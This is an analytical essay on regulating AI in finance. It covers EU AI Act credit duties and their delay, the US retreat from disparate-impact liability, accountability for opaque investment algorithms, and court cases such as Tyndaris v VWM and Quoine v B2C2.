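Lenders and insurers that use a system must follow its instructions, keep its logs, monitor how it works and have trained people with real authority oversee it. They must check that any data they feed into it are relevant, and tell applicants that they are using it. Before first using it, they must assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights. Applicants harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

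If a model refuses minority applicants far more often than others, a careful provider should discover it, but the EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on how unequal results may be. Its requirement that data be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" is no more exact. Lawmakers left much of the detail to technical standards, which were late.

The duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that they were postponed so that companies would have standards and guidelines first. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission wanted the start to depend on its decision that these were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date and chose 2 December 2027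 for credit and insurance systems. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the original deadline.

A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and change little. Those whose models keep learning will have to decide when learning counts as a significant design change.

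The amendments also help providers find bias. According to Cuatrecasas, a new Article 4a allows them, as an exception, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymized data would not work, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Without permission of this kind, a provider could struggle to discover that a postcode was a proxy for ethnicity.

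### Unequal outcomes in US law

When Truby and colleagues wrote, US law had a rule that suited Ben's case better than Article 22. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. From 1977 its implementing regulation, Regulation B, recognized an "effects test", according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. The test allowed for disparate-impact liability, meaning that a practice with discriminatory effects could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless the lender could justify it.

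On 22 April 2026, five days after the banking agencies replaced their guidance on models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test of unequal outcomes, effective 21 July. The CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. Lenders must still notify applicants of refusals, so under this federal rule Ben would keep something like a right to an explanation but lose the test.

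A law that prohibits only intentional discrimination does not cover the case that worried Truby and colleagues, in which a model develops a bias that nobody programmed. A bank that deliberately used postcodes to exclude a minority would still break the law, but an applicant would probably have no claim under the revised rule if the bank's model had learned to use postcodes on its own and nobody at the bank had noticed.

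Other law fills part of the gap. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and in 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that people can bring disparate-impact claims under it (NLIHC, *Memo to Members*). In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its regulations on such claims and leaving the matter to the courts, but this wouldn't overturn the ruling. Fourteen state attorneys general also issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

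The federal change is also being challenged in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in May, and the NFHA (2026) argues in the complaint that the Bureau has contradicted fifty years of consistent authority. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two more organizations sued in October. The first plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority "may well" agree with the Bureau.

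HUD (2026) objects to disparate-impact liability in an August proposal on recipients of federal housing funds. It argues that an organization can't know whether it is at risk without investigating outcomes by race, and then has an incentive to balance those outcomes by treating people differently. Mortgage lenders similarly claim that New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

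This is a real danger if a bank sets a separate cut-off for each group. But the bank in the example could give area less weight for everyone, without using any applicant's race in the calculation. It would have looked at race to find the problem, and some critics would object to that, but it is hard to see how else it could find a proxy that nobody had included on purpose.

### The objection about cost and delay

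European law now includes most of what Truby and colleagues wanted from lenders, but at the end of 2026 applicants could rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and their data rights. The checks on the models would not apply for another year. US federal law had moved in the opposite direction on unequal outcomes.

A critic could fairly cite the European delay as evidence against binding rules. Legislators imposed duties before anyone had agreed how to meet them, then had to postpone them at the last moment. Firms that prepared for August 2026 may have spent money guessing how to comply, which small lenders can least afford. Lenders may also pass their costs on to borrowers by charging higher interest rates, or make fewer loans.

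The delay shows that detailed duties are hard to write early, as Truby and colleagues admitted. But Article 22 needed no technical standards, and the Court of Justice applied its 2016 text to modern credit scoring. Small lenders can share the cost of complying with the AI Act, because a provider can do much of the work once for a system that many of them buy. Any competent bank already tests how well its model predicts default, so comparing results by group should add fairly little expense, apart from the trouble of obtaining the data lawfully. Postponement also harms applicants like Ben, and that harm doesn't appear in any bank's accounts.

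## Investment algorithms: opacity and who answers for losses

An investor who loses money will notice, unlike a bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower, but it is hard to know whether anyone did something wrong. A loss is weak evidence that the adviser acted improperly, because an investment can make or lose money whether the advice was good or bad.

A financial adviser has a fiduciary duty to put clients' interests first. Truby and colleagues ask how anyone can check that an adviser met this duty if the advice came from a "black box", a system whose reasoning people can't follow. They treat this as a problem of model risk, which SR 11-7 covered for US banks, and of explainability, which is how well people can learn why a system produced a given output. The problem gets worse if the system changes its own parameters after the firm sets them. Anthony Todd of the London fund manager Aspect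 Capital said that a manager using machine learning might be unable to explain why it held a position, according to Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*.

### Checking advice from a system that changes

In an invented example, Clara is 68 and asks an automated adviser in March where to put savings that she will need in three years. It recommends a fund that holds mostly shares and belongs to the adviser's parent company. Shares fall, and Clara complains in September. By then the system has adjusted its parameters every night for six months, so the model that advised her is no longer in use. An investigator could still do quite a lot:

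- **Compare the advice with the client.** A fund of mostly shares is a poor choice for someone who needs the money in three years, whatever the system's reasons. This check requires no access to the model.
- **Rerun the March model**, if the firm kept a copy of it and of Clara's data. If the system gives the same advice to a 30-year-old who is saving for retirement, it ignored facts that should have mattered.
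- **Test for a conflict of interest.** The investigator could offer the system two funds with the same holdings and charges, one from the parent company and one from a competitor. If it picks the parent's fund for 900 of 1,000 test clients, it favours the parent, even if nobody programmed it to.

These checks cover suitability and loyalty, which are what an adviser's duties mostly concern, though none would show step by step how the model reached its answer. The last two checks work only if the firm saved the March version of the model. A binding rule could require this in advance, which matters because a judge can't recreate that version afterwards. So for advice, a system that changes itself is largely a record-keeping problem. Trading is harder, because a forecast that shares will rise can be both reasonable and wrong.

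Truby and colleagues suggest looking at the parameters a firm originally gave its system, since these reveal what the firm intended. They admit that a regulated firm is unlikely to be naive enough to program a system to pursue profit regardless of the consequences. The original settings are also poor evidence about a system that has since changed them.

### Who should pay

Truby and colleagues want accountability, but they are reluctant to make anyone in particular liable. They question whether programmers can answer for the output of a system whose parameters they did not set. They also warn that making the system's owner liable would "hamper innovation", because owners would handicap their systems to keep them under human control. Truby and colleagues don't suggest anyone else to hold liable, so if neither the programmer nor the owner pays, the client bears the loss.

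The warning also fits badly with the paper's call for human oversight, because it treats human control as a drawback of imposing liability. Both could be right if most investment decisions don't need human oversight.

Liability wouldn't always lead owners to handicap their systems. Suppose an autonomous system earns a firm $5 million a year more than a supervised one, and causes $2 million a year in client losses that the firm has to repay. The firm would still use it, but if the losses were $8 million, it would add supervision, which is the right result.

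The worry is more serious for a small firm that one large claim could bankrupt. Insurance could help. The law firm Simmons & Simmons predicted in *AI-powered investments* (2019) that firms would try to pass such losses on to insurers, who might demand minimum standards of testing in return. Insurers would then impose ex ante rules by contract.

### Tyndaris v VWM

Truby and colleagues cite a case then pending in London, in which they say a client lost $20 million "due to the trading decisions" of an algorithm. The client was VWM, the investment company of a man named Li. On 29 November 2017 it hired Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco. According to Simmons & Simmons, who reviewed the parties' legal submissions, VWM wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. The trading signals would come from K1, an AI system that ran on a supercomputer. Tyndaris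 said that it had tested K1 extensively and that the system could predict market sentiment by applying machine learning to live news and social media.

Live trading began in December. K1 traded at most once a morning, and went days without trading because it found no strong trend. Financial Advisor reports that on 14 February 2018 it ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of large US companies, because it predicted that the index would rise. Then new data showed US inflation rising faster than expected, and the index fell, triggering K1's stop-loss, a preset level at which a broker sells to limit losses. The level was 1.4%, or $21 million on a $1.5 billion order, and the fund lost $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours. VWM suspended trading the same day, with total losses of about $22 million.

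Tyndaris sued for unpaid fees of almost $3 million. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. Much of the argument was about the stop-loss. Li claimed Tyndaris had promised that K1 would set the level itself each day with "deep-learning capability", and his lawyers called the actual level crude. Costa, a director of Tyndaris, said he had told Li that humans would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company developed K1, said the system was never designed to set stop-losses, and that Tyndaris decided whether and how to act on its signals.

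Opacity therefore mattered less than the 2020 article implies. K1's prediction may have been impossible to explain, but the rest of the loss, including the arithmetic, is easy to follow. The parties disputed what one man had told another and a number that, if Costa was right, a human had chosen. Truby and colleagues prejudge that dispute when they blame the algorithm's decisions.

The trial was due to start on 22 April 2020. That day Mrs Justice Moulder ruled on security for costs, money that a claimant pays into court in case it loses and owes the other side's legal costs. Tyndaris had paid $487,500 of the required $750,000 and said it could not pay the rest. In the High Court's *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM Ltd* (2020), the judge found its evidence unconvincing and told it to pay or lose its claim. The parties settled in May, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025).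 "Banking on AI" came out the same month. The court never ruled on how K1 worked or how much testing and human intervention a prudent manager would have provided.

Few investors could have afforded to take the case even that far. The High Court of Justice had approved a budget of about $900,000 for VWM's defence against the fee claim alone. Someone with $10,000 in an automated fund can't spend that much on lawyers, so a rule that makes the firm test its system and keep records would help them more than a right to sue.

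Simmons & Simmons thought that a future defendant might argue that the AI's independent decisions broke the chain of causation between the firm and the loss, but doubted that this would persuade a court. A Canadian tribunal has since rejected a similar argument. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found this remarkable and made the airline pay, as Collyer Bristow explain. The dispute was small, but the same reasoning would fit a robo-adviser that misdescribes a fund.

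### B2C2 v Quoine

A Singapore case about cryptocurrency did reach judgment. Quoine ran an exchange, and B2C2 traded on it by algorithm. A serious error in Quoine's software gave B2C2 a windfall, according to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021). Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which can release a party from a contract if it made a mistake and the other party knew about it. But computers had made the trades, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge counted.

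The trial judge looked at the programmer's state of mind when writing the software, because the program was "largely deterministic". Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that a deterministic algorithm always gives the same output for the same input and can't develop its own responses. In February 2020, the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. The judges asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the algorithm's offer, and whether the programmer had acted to take advantage of this.

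They also extended the relevant period up to when the contract was formed, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. A programmer who wrote an algorithm innocently, but later discovered a fault in the exchange and left the algorithm running to exploit it, would therefore no longer be protected.

This approach works much less well for a system that learns. Suppose such a system found a fault in an exchange and exploited it without any human noticing. If the court asked only what the programmer knew, the owner could probably keep the profit, and the less the owner's staff understood the system, the safer the owner would be. The court might do better to ask whether the owner took reasonable care to detect such behaviour. The Singapore ruling also concerns when a contract is binding, so it wouldn't settle whether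 a manager like Tyndaris had used a model carelessly.

In other disputes, opacity harms the firm that owns the system. A firm can sue a fraudster for deceiving its automated system, but it must prove that the system relied on the false information. In *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, a note on an English case brought by Denmark's tax authority, the law firm Dechert warns that firms will struggle to prove this if they can't explain how their systems work.

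### The SEC's cases against investment advisers

Truby and colleagues give one example of an adviser who had already been held to account. They say the adviser wrongly deleted a risk control from a model and clients were not told. Their source is an SEC (2018) press release from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment advisers, but it describes two different cases:

- Wealthfront told clients that it would monitor their accounts for "wash sales", transactions that can cancel the tax benefit of selling an investment at a loss. It didn't, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts in that tax strategy. It paid a $250,000 penalty.
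- Hedgeable advertised its clients' returns using less than 4% of their accounts, which had done better than average. It paid $80,000.

Neither firm deleted a risk control. The SEC's earlier case against AXA Rosenberg, a Californian money manager, is much closer. A coding error in its investment model disabled a key risk control, according to CBS News' *AXA Rosenberg Paying $242M To Settle Case On Code*. The SEC (2011) charged Barr Rosenberg, the co-founder who had developed the model, with fraud, alleging that he learned of the error in June 2009 and told others to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately. The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. The SEC (2012) returned all of this to them and imposed a further $27.5 million in penalties. Truby and colleagues may have had this case in mind, although the control failed because of a mistake rather than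 a deliberate deletion.

In all three cases the SEC punished people for misleading clients, which it could prove without establishing who is responsible for an algorithm. AXA Rosenberg also shows that a firm may have to repay all the losses its faulty model caused. Quantitative investing continued after that case, but this is weak evidence against the warning about innovation, because a firm could have avoided the fraud charges by telling clients the truth.

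In a more recent US case that also involved deception, the head of Tadrus Capital admitted in February 2025 that he had lied to investors who put more than $5 million into his supposedly AI-powered hedge fund (Bishop, 2025, *Fake Hedge Funder Pleads Out To $5M AI Trading Scam*). He had guaranteed them double-digit returns. That December he finalized a parallel $4.1 million settlement with the SEC, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Tadrus et al* (2023). He committed fraud through what he told investors about AI, so the case doesn't help decide who should pay when a real system trades badly.

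### Rules that already covered trading algorithms

Truby and colleagues write that firms were experimenting with AI "largely outside specific regulatory parameters". This was an exaggeration for investment firms in the EU. The paper doesn't discuss MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, which had applied since 2018 and covers trading algorithms whether or not they learn. Its Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6) requires firms to test their trading algorithms, reassess them regularly and have a kill switch. Firms must also flag algorithmic trades and give national regulators details of their strategies on request.

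MiFID II also requires advisers to recommend suitable investments and give retail clients a written statement of how the advice meets their needs. In the United Kingdom, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior managers personally accountable for their parts of the business. Firms must also certify at least once a year that the staff responsible for algorithmic trading are fit for the job.

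The best reply for Truby and colleagues is that these rules barely cover transparency. RTS 6 doesn't mention it. MiFID II requires firms to understand the financial instruments they recommend, which on a strict reading rules out an opaque system that picks investments. But a firm can understand a fund without knowing why its system chose it for Clara. Her written statement could describe the fund's merits and leave out the system's preference for the parent company. The EU AI Act doesn't fill the gap either, because its high-risk list leaves out investment advice.

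Testing and kill switches also have limits. K1's stop-loss, an automatic safeguard, locked in the loss a few hours before the market recovered. Still, the legal gap is narrower than "Banking on AI" suggested in 2020. A duty to save each version of a model and be able to reproduce its advice would close much of that gap without a new body of AI law.

### Making named managers responsible

Dirk Zetzsche, Douglas Arner, Ross Buckley and Brian Tang proposed a different answer in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2020), a few months before "Banking on AI" appeared. They argue that regulators can't control AI well from outside, even with unlimited money and expertise. Developers know far more about a system than regulators do, its behaviour can change with each day's data, and it may interact with other systems in unexpected ways. They would therefore use regulation to strengthen control inside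 the firm by making particular managers responsible for its AI, sometimes supported by an independent review committee.

*Regulating AI in Finance*, by Zetzsche and colleagues, proposes that managers answer for staff, outside contractors and technology. If a regulator took action, a manager's best defence would be to show that they had done due diligence and could explain the system. Managers would therefore have a personal reason to refuse a system that nobody could explain to them. Truby and colleagues cite the paper for its account of AI's uses and data risks, but don't discuss this proposal.

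Under such a regime, a named manager at Tyndaris would have had to answer for K1 even though another company built it. That manager would have had good reason to find out who was setting the stop-loss and record it in writing before trading began. Doing so might have prevented the dispute, even if it didn't prevent the loss.

The proposal doesn't settle how strictly managers should be held responsible. Zetzsche and colleagues write that managers will "nonetheless be responsible" if the AI misbehaves, but they also treat due diligence as a defence. A careful manager could deploy a harmful system without penalty if that defence always worked, but if it never did, managers might avoid useful AI for the same reason that Truby and colleagues expect owners to. In 2019 James Proudman of the Bank of England asked what "reasonable steps" would mean for people in charge of machines that learn and change.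 A regulator would have to answer that question before it could punish anyone fairly.

Punishing a manager also doesn't compensate the client. Few individuals could repay $22 million, so someone in VWM's position would still need a claim against the firm. The two kinds of responsibility work best together, with the firm paying for losses its carelessness caused and the manager facing a fine or a ban for failing to prevent them.
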